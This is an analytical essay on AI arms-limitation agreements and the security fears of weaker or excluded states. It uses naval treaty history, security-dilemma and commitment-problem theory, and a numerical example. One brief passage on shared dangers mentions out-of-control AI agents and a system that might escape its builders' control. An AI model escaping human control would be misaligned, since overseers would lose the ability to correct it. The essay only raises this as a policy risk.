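# Whether AI development agreements must address the security fears of excluded or lagging states

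## What does it mean for an arms agreement to address a state's security fears?

In autumn 2026 governments and AI companies disagreed over whether to limit the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) and which states should have a say. The Straits Times article *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) used "pacing" to mean slowing capability gains so that safety work has time to keep up. At their September summit, the United States and China agreed only to a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) noted that these measures restrain neither side's AI work and include no verification. A few days before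 the summit, 22 leaders and ministers from twenty other countries and the European Commission had asked UN members to explore an international institution, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. After the summit, *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, complained that the two leading powers had "built a private room for themselves".

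A limitation agreement is one in which states cap, slow or forbid the building of a capability they could otherwise develop. If some of these governments negotiated one for AI, one party, the leading state, would be ahead when they signed, and any lagging state would have to consider what the others could do to it with their lead. A security fear is a state's expectation that others could attack, coerce or dominate it because of the balance of power the agreement leaves. The question here is whether an AI agreement can be reached, and survive, without addressing such fears. Most of the evidence on this comes from older weapons.

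The definition is narrower than the everyday sense of a state's "concerns". A government may resent an agreement because it keeps the country poor, or because a lower rank is humiliating, without expecting anyone to coerce it. When the signatories of the September call asked for oversight that does not widen the gap in access to the benefits of AI, they seemed to be speaking about prosperity. But such motives do mix with security fears, because a country that depends on foreigners for its AI may well come to expect coercion.

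On one reading, an arms agreement addresses a state's security fears when its terms lead the state's leaders to expect more safety with the agreement than without it. No treaty can be expected to remove those fears altogether, so the fair comparison is with the arms race the state would otherwise face. A lagging state might sensibly accept an inferior position if racing a richer rival would leave it even further behind. Its leaders must also be able to see the improvement, because a rival's secret decision to disarm would make them safer without reducing their fear.

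### Signing, complying and lasting

People who hold that an agreement must meet security fears may have any of three claims in mind:

1. A state will sign only if the agreement meets its fears.
2. A state that has signed will comply only if the agreement meets its fears.
3. The agreement will last only if it goes on meeting those fears as conditions change.

Evidence for one of these is not always evidence for the others. A government decides once whether to sign, and a loan, a threat or an ally's displeasure can sway that decision. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme, so a signature by itself proves little about what the signatory expects of its rivals.

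Governments decide again every year whether to comply with an agreement, taking into account what the others are doing. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that reciprocity is the main reason states keep to limits and that an agreement's legal status matters little. They draw on James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow studied conduct in battle, and what states build in peacetime may follow a different pattern. But if reciprocity does govern compliance, fear that a rival is cheating pushes a state to cheat, while fear of how the rival would retaliate holds it back. An agreement that calmed both fears would not obviously be more stable than one that calmed neither.

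A balance that reassured every party at signature can later shift. Lamberth and Scharre cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, both between Washington and Moscow, as agreements that worked for a period until technology or politics changed. The United States, the stronger party, left the ABM Treaty in 2002, so a theory about the fears of lagging states covers only some of the ways a treaty can end.

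### Lagging inside, excluded outside

A lagging state, in the strict sense, is a party to the agreement or wants to become one. Japan was a lagging state in 1922, when it signed the Washington Naval Treaty and accepted three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each keep. Such a state makes a promise and can claim promises in return. It worries about whether its allowance is enough to defend it and whether the inequality will be permanent. Negotiators can address both worries in the text, because the state takes part in the talks and can say what would satisfy it.

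An excluded state is one that has no part in making an agreement or stays outside it, whether or not by choice. China was outside the INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Nobody had a right to inspect China under the treaty, and it built many missiles of this class. When the United States withdrew in 2019, American officials cited those missiles along with a Russian violation. China's arsenal damaged the treaty by giving the United States a reason to want to be free of its limits, and this did not depend on China fearing the treaty.

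Other outsiders fear that the members, once safe from one another, will write rules for everybody else, a fear that a lagging party need not share. The Tribune's columnist expected a US–China channel to do roughly this. Terms inside the treaty cannot easily address this fear, because the excluded state has no rights under it. That state would need an invitation to join or a separate promise.

An excluded state's fears matter more to an agreement's survival the more capable that state is of building the weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that limits are more feasible when few states need to agree. Two were often enough during the Cold War, but limits on widespread weapons need more. It also matters which states agree. The study quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that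 a ban is hard to call a success if most of the world ratifies it but the weapon's producers do not. A state with no prospect of building the weapon may have a strong moral claim to be heard and still be unable to bring the agreement down.

### The security dilemma, limits and breakout

States that want only to be safe can end up threatening one another. Suppose one state, unsure of its neighbour, builds up its forces for defence. The neighbour sees the new weapons but cannot be sure why they were built, so it builds up its own forces as a precaution. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. After several rounds, both have spent a great deal and neither is safer. The political theorist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attack is easier than defence and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike.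 A possible example in AI policy is Amodei's essay, which, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" and to stop selling China advanced chips. He means this as protection against authoritarian governments, but a planner in Beijing could understandably read it as a plan for domination.

A limit is one way to address a state's security fears, because each side stops only if the other does. Lamberth and Scharre use "arms limitation" only for treaties that allow a weapon but cap its quantity, as the New START Treaty did for nuclear forces. A wider sense of "limit" is more useful for AI, because the proposals include slowing development and banning some of it.

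Unequal parties may agree to a ratio limit, which sets their allowances in a fixed proportion, such as the 5:5:3 naval ratio of 1922. A ratio keeps the parties in the same order, but the absolute gap between them depends on how high they set the ceiling. At five to three, a state with 500,000 tons of ships has 200,000 more than a rival with 300,000. Halving both fleets cuts the gap to 100,000 tons without changing the ratio. A lagging state may therefore care more about a low ceiling than about a more favorable ratio.

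Verification is how parties check that the others are keeping to the limit. They can use formal inspections, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, or rely on their own intelligence services, as Washington and Moscow did for the ABM Treaty. But verification can also add to a state's fears. Lamberth and Scharre quote Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on this trade-off, which is that the transparency that shows one side that the other is complying may also show it where the other is vulnerable. A weak state may have good reason to hide its weakness, and inspections that reassure its rival would then alarm its own military leaders.

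Breakout is a party's sudden move past the limit, faster than the others can respond. A little arithmetic makes the danger plain. Let B be the time a violator needs to turn its violation into an advantage that the others cannot withstand, D the time the others need to detect it, and R the time they then need to match it. The limit protects them only while

B > D + R.

If detection takes four months and catching up takes eight, a violator succeeds if it needs ten months but fails if it needs eighteen. Better inspection shortens the time to detect a violation (D), and keeping shipyards or laboratories ready shortens the time to catch up (R). But to the other side, this readiness looks much like preparation for a breakout, so the treaty recreates the security dilemma it was supposed to end. Catch-up times can also differ, since a leading state with large industrial reserves might need three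 months where a lagging one needs twelve. The same inspections can then satisfy the leader and leave the laggard in danger, even if both are honest about what the inspectors find.

### How terms can answer a fear

An arms agreement can address a state's security fears most directly through the numerical limits it sets. These limits can be equal, or they can favour the weaker side, for instance by letting it build up to a ceiling while the leader adds no arms. Limits that favour the weaker side require a real concession from the leader, which will want a reason to make it.

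Geographic restraint limits where weapons can be placed rather than how many a state can have. A fleet with no base within reach of a state threatens it less than an equally large fleet based nearby. States have also agreed to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed and out of space, and military bases out of Antarctica. This method is hard to apply to software, which isn't tied to a physical location.

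A security guarantee is a promise by stronger states to defend a weaker state, or not to attack it, in return for its restraint. Such a promise is easy to write down, but it addresses the weaker state's fears only if that state believes future governments will keep it too.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) lists benefit-sharing and restraint in the most destabilising uses among the arrangements that could reduce the risks of an AI arms race. Restraint bears more directly on security than benefit-sharing does. A state that receives medicines and software from a rival is better off, but receiving them may also make it easier to coerce if the rival can cut off the supply.

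Inspection addresses a state's fear of being cheated, within the limits that Coe and Vaynman describe, and a right to leave addresses its fear of being trapped. Before they ratified the Geneva Gas Protocol of 1925, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each declared that it would no longer bind them if any one country broke it. Such a clause makes signing safer for a nervous state, but it may also make the agreement less likely to last, because the other parties know that the restraint may end.

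### Pressure, shared danger and cost

Pressure is an alternative to reassurance. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) grants that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States must be prepared to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. An advocate of reassurance would start from the same premise but propose the opposite remedy. Pressure may well get a state to sign, but it is more doubtful that it can make the state comply, because whoever applies the pressure must keep it up and the state under it has good reason to look for a way to escape.

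Shared dangers can give a state a different reason for restraint. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists hacking of infrastructure, help with bioweapons and out-of-control AI agents among the risks that concern both powers. If a government believed that a more capable system would probably escape its control, it would have a reason not to build one whatever its rival did, and the security dilemma would weaken. This requires the government to see the system as a danger to whoever builds it, because a government that fears its rival getting there first will hurry to build its own.

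A state that is short of money may also accept an arms limit that does nothing to ease its security fears. CNAS describes the wish to avoid a costly naval race as a primary motive for the 1922 naval treaty.

The events of autumn 2026 do not settle which of these accounts is right. The United States and China both acknowledged common risks but agreed only to a dialogue, so a shared danger had not been enough up to then to make them go further. Chinese fears alone do not explain this. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open up to the other. The leading state did not want a limit, and reassuring the lagging one would not have changed that.

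### What would count against the claim

The clearest counterexample would be a lasting agreement that gave the weaker party no reassurance. One clear case would show that reassurance is not strictly necessary, and several would suggest that pressure, danger or the wish to save money can regularly take its place. A collapse despite generous reassurance is weaker evidence, because it shows only that reassurance is not sufficient, which few would dispute. Still, if well-reassured states left agreements about as often as neglected ones, there would be reason to doubt that reassurance helps agreements last.

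Either test is easy to manipulate, because an analyst can always say afterwards that the weaker party must have felt safe if the agreement lasted, or must have been afraid if it failed. Evidence of the fear therefore has to come from what the party's leaders said and did before the outcome, and evidence of reassurance from the terms they received. "Lasting" needs similar care, since Lamberth and Scharre, like the CNAS study, treat success as a matter of degree. An agreement that broke down after ten years may still have done most of what its makers wanted.

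How much security fears matter also depends on the weapon. Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet during the First World War without receiving any reassurance, after reports that French and British troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with it. But no state's survival depended on a bayonet, so we can infer little from this case about battleships or nuclear weapons, where a government that gives something up has to consider what might happen to it afterward.

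## Why would a weaker state refuse a limit, or leave one later?

Governments can fail to agree on a limit even when each would like everyone to keep to it. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained this with Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt. A group of hunters will trap a stag and eat well if all of them stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Although every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, each will leave if he suspects that another is about to. Voicing that suspicion makes matters worse, because it gives the others reason to doubt him too.

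Real governments have reasoned this way. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the Persian-Afghan border. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built one, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and end up where they started. The author concluded that Britain should build, but he never considered the case in which neither side did.

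### When restraint is possible

A state deciding whether to arm has four outcomes to compare: both sides hold back, both arm, it arms alone, or it holds back alone. Jervis thought fear of holding back alone drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does before responding. Some Americans opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb because they believed the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while. The programme's supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

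A leading state usually has this kind of margin and a lagging state often does not, so the same treaty is riskier for the lagging state. The leader's safety can also threaten others. Jervis points out that a state which is safe because it is stronger than everyone else is in a position to exploit them. He thought cooperation was most likely when a state would lose little if the other side cheated but a great deal if cooperation ended altogether.

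Inspections help by giving warning. Dividing one large bargain into many small ones also helps, because neither side then loses much from a single betrayal. But today's leaders cannot bind their successors, and inspectors cannot find out what a future government will want.

### The commitment problem

Agreements can also fail between states that understand each other's motives perfectly. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because war is costly, there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they fail to reach it is a commitment problem, in which at least one side would have an incentive to break the settlement later and no higher authority can hold it to its word. The other side foresees this and refuses a deal that would have suited both.

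Fearon's example is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad in a European war. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press them for more, and the Winter War followed. The islands were a source of military power, so handing them over would have weakened Finland in the next negotiation. Likewise, a state that gives up a weapons programme loses some of its ability to resist the next demand.

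Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when the problem becomes severe enough to cause a war. A state that is weak now but growing must buy off its stronger rival with promises about the future. Once it has grown, it can do better by breaking them. The rival knows this and fights while it still has the advantage. Suppose that war destroys a share *d* of whatever the two sides are disputing, and that the growing state's chance of winning is about to rise by *s*. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining state fights now when

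s × (1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the declining state would fight only if *s*, the rise in its rival's chance of winning, exceeded 25 percentage points. It would fight to prevent a rise from 40 to 70 per cent, but would settle if the chance rose only to 60 per cent.

Neither author was writing about arms treaties, but their reasoning applies to an arms race too, since a race, like a war, is a wasteful way to settle who gets what. A limit can itself shift power. The lagging state's engineers may move to other work while the limit holds, but a leader with a large civilian industry keeps its skills. Some years later, the leader could renegotiate the terms from a much stronger position. A lagging state that expects this has reason to race while it still has a chance, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights because it fears the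 peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

Declarations of peaceful intent do little to reassure a weaker state, because the problem is what the stronger party will later be able to gain. Fearon notes that Russia before 1914 might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but that the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. He thought that transferring some sources of power could help, as when European states that gained territory let others make compensating gains. A leading state that wants a limit might therefore do better to give up some source of power than to explain its intentions.

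Small steps are a less complete remedy than Jervis's account suggests. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. The two sides never fight, but the stronger one keeps making demands, each just small enough that the weaker one prefers conceding to war. A lagging state could lose a great deal this way without ever being better off resisting.

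### Inspection and exposure

Openness may not resolve this suspicion, because a state can be worse off for revealing its capabilities. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders had a better idea than Russia's of how well the Japanese army would fight. If Russia's leaders had known it too, they might have compromised. But Japan could not explain how it expected to win without making victory less likely, and the Russians would have had no reason to believe an unexplained claim.

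*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is the trade-off between proving compliance and exposing weakness. An inspector who counts the missiles at a base also learns where the base is. If the inspecting side needs to see more than the other can safely show, no inspection regime will suit both, even if both sincerely want the limit. A lagging state can probably show less safely, because it has fewer spare forces to fall back on if a rival finds a weak point.

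Civilian uses also make limits harder to accept. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, and that states do not want to limit the valuable civilian ones. Inspectors may then need to enter commercial plants, where they could learn trade secrets as well as military ones.

The theory would explain why rivals so seldom agree on a limit even when both want one, but it is less useful for explaining the behavior of rivals who aren't seeking one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the design of inspections matters.

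### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a lagging state values catching up with the leader at 100 and losing the race at 20, and has a 0.3 chance of catching up. If the race does not end in catastrophe, its expected value to the state is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. But there is a 0.1 chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for everyone, which the state values at 0, so the expected value of racing is 0.9 × 44 = 39.6.

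The alternative is a treaty that freezes the state in second place. The state values that position at 30, and the treaty cuts the risk of catastrophe to 0.02, so signing is worth 0.98 × 30 = 29.4. The state refuses because staying out is worth about 39.6. For signing to be worth as much, guarantees would have to raise the value of second place by about 10.4, to 40.4 (0.98 × 40.4 ≈ 39.6).

Each row below changes one number and leaves the others as they were.

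| Change | Value of racing | Value of signing without guarantees | Guarantees needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 29.4 | 10.4 |
| The race's catastrophe risk is 0.4 | 26.4 | 29.4 | None |
| The chance of catching up is 0.05 | 21.6 | 29.4 | None |
| The chance of catching up is 0.5 | 54.0 | 29.4 | 25.1 |
| Second place is worth 20 | 39.6 | 19.6 | 20.4 |

With the other numbers fixed, the state signs without guarantees once it estimates the race's catastrophe risk at above about 0.33, or its own chance of catching up at below about 0.16. Either change makes racing less attractive, so the state signs even though it is no safer from the leader.

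A treaty can fail even when everyone has kept it, as the row with a 0.5 chance of catching up shows. Suppose the state signed in return for guarantees worth 10.4, and its industry then grew until it had an even chance of catching up. Racing would now be worth 54, and the state would leave unless the guarantees rose to about 25.1. This is one possible explanation for Japan's exit from the naval treaties in the 1930s.

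The last row shows the commitment problem. Second place is worth 30 only if the leader will not abuse its lead, and a state that expects abuse might value it at 20 and ask for twice as much. Doubt about the guarantees has a similar effect. If the state thinks there is only an even chance that the leader will honour them, a promise must be worth 20.8 if kept to add 10.4.

A real leader would not know these numbers. The lagging state would have good reason to exaggerate its fears, because a state that seems to need 20 may get 20 when 10.4 would have been enough. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of fear, since it may be holding out for better terms. The people deciding may also put their own interests ahead of the state's. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would help it stay in office, and a faction might choose an arms race for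 the same reason.

### Three routes to a signature, and how each can fade

Reassurance works by improving the position of the state in second place. Around 1960 some American analysts thought it would be good for both sides if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because a rival that did not fear a first strike would have less reason to act rashly. But as Jervis recognised, a state that makes its rival less vulnerable loses some of its power to coerce that rival, and the rival may take advantage of its new safety to do harm. A later government may also decide that its predecessor gave away too much.

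The second route is shared danger, which makes racing worth less. It works only while both sides keep believing in the danger. If several years pass without an accident and the state lowers its estimate of the race's catastrophe risk from 0.4 to 0.1, it will prefer racing again and want to leave the limit. A pause that made the technology safer could have this effect, although the limit might also matter less by then.

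If both sides fear a breakdown above everything else, the side that can more credibly threaten one can extract concessions from the other. Jervis mentions de Gaulle, who got his way in the Common Market by threatening to break it up. A lagging state that fears catastrophe more than the leader does may accept poor terms and later resent them.

Pressure also makes racing less worthwhile by cutting the lagging state's chance of catching up. Threats to throttle China's AI progress are an example. If the lagging state finds other suppliers and its chance rises from 0.05 back to 0.3, it has the same reason to refuse a limit as before. Jervis warned that coercion tends to fail in the short run unless it can make deadlock the other side's worst outcome. In the long run, he warned, it may convince the other side that it faces an aggressor.

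In the example, a state with a 0.05 chance of catching up values racing at 21.6 and signing at 29.4. But if the pressure persuades it that the leader means to dominate it, and it lowers the value it places on second place from 30 to 20, signing is worth only 19.6. It then refuses to sign, even though it has little chance of catching up.

### Gray's objection

Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the Reagan administration, argued in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) that arms control is possible only where it is least needed. States on good terms can agree to limits but were unlikely to fight anyway, while the hostility that makes enemies need limits also prevents them from agreeing. On this view, changing the terms of an agreement would do little to help.

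An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, restates the sceptics' case that opponents with hostile designs are unlikely to limit capabilities they consider critical, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. If so, the time a state needs to answer a breakout depends on both its industrial capacity and its politicians' willingness to admit that a breakout has happened.

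Some evidence supports Gray. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, and they use this to explain why states have broadly renounced chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones. Some adversaries also want more than safety. Jervis, despite his interest in reassurance, thought that British leaders in the 1930s had mistaken Hitler for a man with limited grievances, and that their attempts to satisfy him helped to destroy Europe. Powell adds that Britain moved towards war as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war began, Lord Halifax, the Foreign Secretary, wrote, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

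But hostility can also push a state towards signing, whereas Gray's argument works only if it always pushes towards refusal. Enemies put a low value on second place, but they may also have more to fear from a race. If second place is worth 20 and the race carries a 0.6 risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 17.6 and signing 19.6, so the state signs a treaty with a rival it distrusts. This does not show that real governments ever become that frightened, but their hostility alone does not determine whether they will refuse.

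Enemies may also sign for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of negotiation, which are disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued a mixture of them in the ABM Treaty of 1972. A government that hopes to gain an advantage from a treaty does not have to trust the other party. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, looked beyond the American–Russian record and found agreements reached in tense periods as well as in better ones. According to New Books Network (2026), Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible. If so, the level of hostility alone does not determine whether adversaries reach agreements.

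Gray was right that limits on important weapons are rare between enemies, and Coe and Vaynman would agree. The claim that such limits are impossible is harder to defend. A sceptic can say, with some justification, that neither side gave up much under the ABM Treaty because the missile defences of the time worked badly. That argument needs evidence of what the defences could do and what each government believed about them. If two enemies' signatures are taken as proof that they had little to lose, no treaty could count as evidence against Gray.

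## What did weaker navies get in return for accepting limits?

Before nuclear weapons, rival powers tried harder to limit battleships than any other weapon. Battleships were very expensive and took years to build in open shipyards, so a state could not secretly build a fleet of them. Because inspection was a minor problem, negotiators argued mainly about what each side would get. Argentina and Chile agreed on a limit in 1902, Britain and Germany failed to agree on one in 1912, and five powers agreed on one at Washington in 1922.

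### Two attempts before the First World War

Argentina and Chile spent the 1890s competing to buy European warships while they disputed their border in the Andes. An 1881 treaty had put the line along the highest peaks that divide the waters. In Patagonia the highest peaks and the watershed lie in different places, and each government chose the reading that gave it more land. They had already asked the British Crown to arbitrate the border when they signed the pacts of May 1902. The naval pact obliged both to give up the warships they had on order, make their fleets roughly equal, and buy no more warships for five years without eighteen months' notice. A companion treaty committed them to arbitrate future disputes.

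Chile feared that Argentina would side with Peru and Bolivia, which had lost territory to Chile in the war of 1879–83. In the pacts, Argentina disclaimed any wish to interfere in other countries' affairs, and Chile disclaimed any expansion beyond what existing treaties gave it. Edward VII's award then settled the border in November 1902. The pacts and the award thus addressed the quarrel that had led both governments to buy ships. The case is less useful for judging what a weaker state needs, because the two fleets were nearly equal, both treasuries were short of money, and British diplomats were urging both sides to settle. After the limit expired, Brazil, which had no part in it, ordered dreadnoughts (the new all-big-gun battleships), and Argentina and Chile soon ordered their own.

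In 1912 Germany had a weaker navy than Britain but probably the strongest army in Europe. That February Lord Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to find out whether Germany would scale back a planned law to expand its fleet. In return, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Britain to pledge to stay neutral if Germany found itself in a war it had not started. The British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, would promise only that Britain would not make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany. The talks failed that spring, and Germany passed its law. Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty, told Parliament that Britain would keep a 60 per cent lead in dreadnoughts.

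Britain's refusal to pledge neutrality was reasonable. Governments can usually argue about who started a war, and a Germany sure of British neutrality might have defeated France and then built ships with the resources of most of Europe. The pledge would have eased Germany's fears by increasing France's and, before long, Britain's. Germany also offered little in return, mainly to build its extra ships more slowly rather than cancel them. It is hard to say whether a better British offer would have worked, since the Kaiser and Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the navy office, were attached to the fleet for reasons that had little to do with safety.

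### What the powers agreed at Washington

By 1921 a similar race was starting among the victors of the First World War. John Maurer, in a chapter of *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), describes an American programme of 1916 to build a navy as strong as any other, and a Japanese "eight-eight" plan for eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain, heavily in debt to American lenders, had reluctantly concluded that it would have to build too. Lloyd George, the prime minister, told his colleagues to expect the same tension as in the pre-war rivalry with Germany.

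On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the Washington conference by proposing that the powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) at once and scrap many of those they had. The treaty that followed, which Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) prints in full, set these ceilings:

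| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Historians usually give the capital-ship ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, but the ceilings of 525,000 and 175,000 tons make the last two figures closer to 1.67. The treaty named the ships each power could keep, and the fleets would reach the agreed tonnages only as new ships replaced old ones. Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, expected this to take until 1942.

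According to *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), the United States gave up 30 ships totaling 845,740 tons. Fifteen were still under construction, and the government had already spent 332 million dollars on them. Britain gave up 20 ships and Japan 18, and each country's ships totaled a little over 400,000 tons. The strongest shipbuilder therefore gave up the most, mainly a lead it would have gained by finishing its new ships.

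Salmond also explained that the negotiators based the proportions on the approximate strength of the existing fleets. Dividing tonnage by each power's need for naval defence would have favoured Britain, with its scattered empire, and dividing it by wealth would have favoured the United States. Using existing strength was generous to Japan in one respect, because its navy was far larger relative to the American navy than its economy was relative to the American economy.

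### Why Japan's planners wanted 70 per cent

The Japanese navy had wanted more than 60 per cent for years. According to Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, its planners assumed that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the fleet waiting for it. The navy therefore believed that the difference between 60 and 70 per cent would decide whether Japan won or lost. If Japan had seven ships for every ten American ones, the American fleet would be only 43 per cent stronger (10 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.43), which was too little, but if Japan had six, it would be 67 per cent stronger (10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.67).

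American planners had reached much the same conclusion. Tokyo had obtained one of their confidential war plans in 1920, and the Japanese naval staff gathered that the United States thought it needed a superiority of at least three to two. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the Japanese delegation's chief naval expert, said this was exactly why the Americans insisted on 60 per cent and the Japanese on 70. The two sides understood each other, so explaining their intentions more fully would not have helped.

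Lanchester's square law, which an English engineer published during the First World War, gives another reason to take the ten points seriously. In a gun battle, a larger fleet has more guns firing and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so on this model fighting strength grows with the square of the number of ships. A fleet 60 per cent as large as its opponent has 36 per cent of the opponent's strength, and one 70 per cent as large has 49 per cent. At either ratio, Japan would lose a straight fight and could expect to win only if the American fleet arrived weakened.

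Distance would weaken the American fleet. A fleet far from home uses up fuel, its hulls foul, its engines wear out, and a damaged ship may have no dock within reach. By one rule of thumb of the period, a fleet lost about a tenth of its strength for every thousand miles it steamed from its base. The rule was crude, but it implied a large loss on the voyage from Hawaii to the Philippines, a distance of nearly 5,000 nautical miles. If the fleet could refit at a large dockyard in Manila or on Guam, it would recover much of the strength it had lost on the way.

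### The freeze on Pacific bases

Article XIX of the treaty forbade the United States, Britain and Japan from building new fortifications or naval bases, or improving repair facilities or coastal defences, in specified Pacific territories. The freeze covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians for the United States, Hong Kong for Britain, and Formosa and several smaller island groups for Japan. Hawaii and the Japanese home islands were exempt. Singapore was also exempt because it lies west of 110 degrees east, where the British zone began.

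Salmond wrote that the purpose was to stop any of the three from reducing the "effective distance" between itself and the others. How much was this worth to Japan? Suppose that, without a forward base, the American fleet could fight with only a fraction *f* of its full strength. A Japanese fleet at 60 per cent would then face odds of 10*f* to 6. These are the same as the odds of 10 to 7 that it would have faced at 70 per cent against a fully refitted fleet when

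*f* = 6/7.

So the freeze made up for the missing ten points if it reduced American strength by at least a seventh. By the rule of thumb, the Americans would have lost that much in the first 1,500 miles. The planners' 50 per cent margin presumably allowed for some of this loss, so the real gain may have been smaller.

Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, thought the bases mattered more than the ratios, and Asada reports that he accepted 60 per cent in return for the freeze. Some American critics also thought the freeze was valuable to Japan. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) reproduces an article which argued that the quarrel over the ratio had obscured Japan's real objective, and called the outcome an "unprecedented naval victory".

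The freeze on Pacific bases was a good answer to Japan's security fear because it did not depend on American goodwill. As in Fearon's remedy, the United States gave up a source of power, its means of fighting near Japan early in a war. A later president could have reversed this only by spending several years building a dockyard, and Japan would have seen the work. The concession was also easy to make because, according to Maurer, neither Washington nor London wanted to pay for strong forward bases anyway. But it left others less secure, since the Philippines and Hong Kong became harder to defend and Japan became the dominant naval power in the western Pacific.

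Two further clauses dealt with the fear of being trapped in the treaty. Article XXI let any party call a conference if a change of circumstances affected its naval security. Article XXIII, which Japan later used, let any party end the treaty on two years' notice, though not before 31 December 1936.

### Keeping *Mutsu*, losing an alliance

Japan also kept *Mutsu*, a nearly complete battleship that Hughes had listed for scrapping. It carried 16-inch guns, and Japanese schoolchildren had given money towards it. The other powers wanted compensation, so the United States completed two more battleships of the *West Virginia* class, and Britain won the right to build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each. Under Hughes's original plan, Japan and the United States would each have kept one ship with 16-inch guns, the largest the treaty allowed. After the compromise, Japan had two and the United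 States three. It is doubtful that Japan gained anything militarily by keeping *Mutsu*, but doing so spared the government the embarrassment of breaking up the pride of its fleet.

The Four-Power Treaty of December 1921 ended the twenty-year-old alliance between Britain and Japan, which the United States disliked. In its place, Britain, Japan, the United States and France agreed that all four would confer if any two of them had a dispute over their Pacific islands. If an outside power threatened them, they would consult "fully and frankly" about what to do. The new treaty was not an alliance, since, as Salmond pointed out, it did not oblige any party to fight. Directory and Chronicle's *Washington Conference Resolutions, 1921* (1922) nevertheless uses the heading "The Quadruple Alliance" for a text that Senator Lodge released on 10 December.

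Japan thus exchanged a security guarantee for a promise to consult. The loss was smaller than it looks, because Britain and Japan had revised their treaty in 1911 so that Britain would not have to fight the United States on Japan's behalf. But the alliance had still given Japan a friend among the great powers. Kato Kanji was bitter that the British delegates sided with the Americans, and he concluded that the two were dictating an unequal treaty to Japan.

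### Reassurance or pressure?

Throughout the conference, American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley read Tokyo's telegrams to its delegates. One from 28 November 1921, which Yardley later published, told the delegation to avoid a clash with the United States and to fall back from 70 per cent to 65 if necessary. As a last resort, the delegation could accept 60, but should then seek a freeze on Pacific defences. Hughes could therefore hold out for 60 with little risk that the Japanese would walk away.

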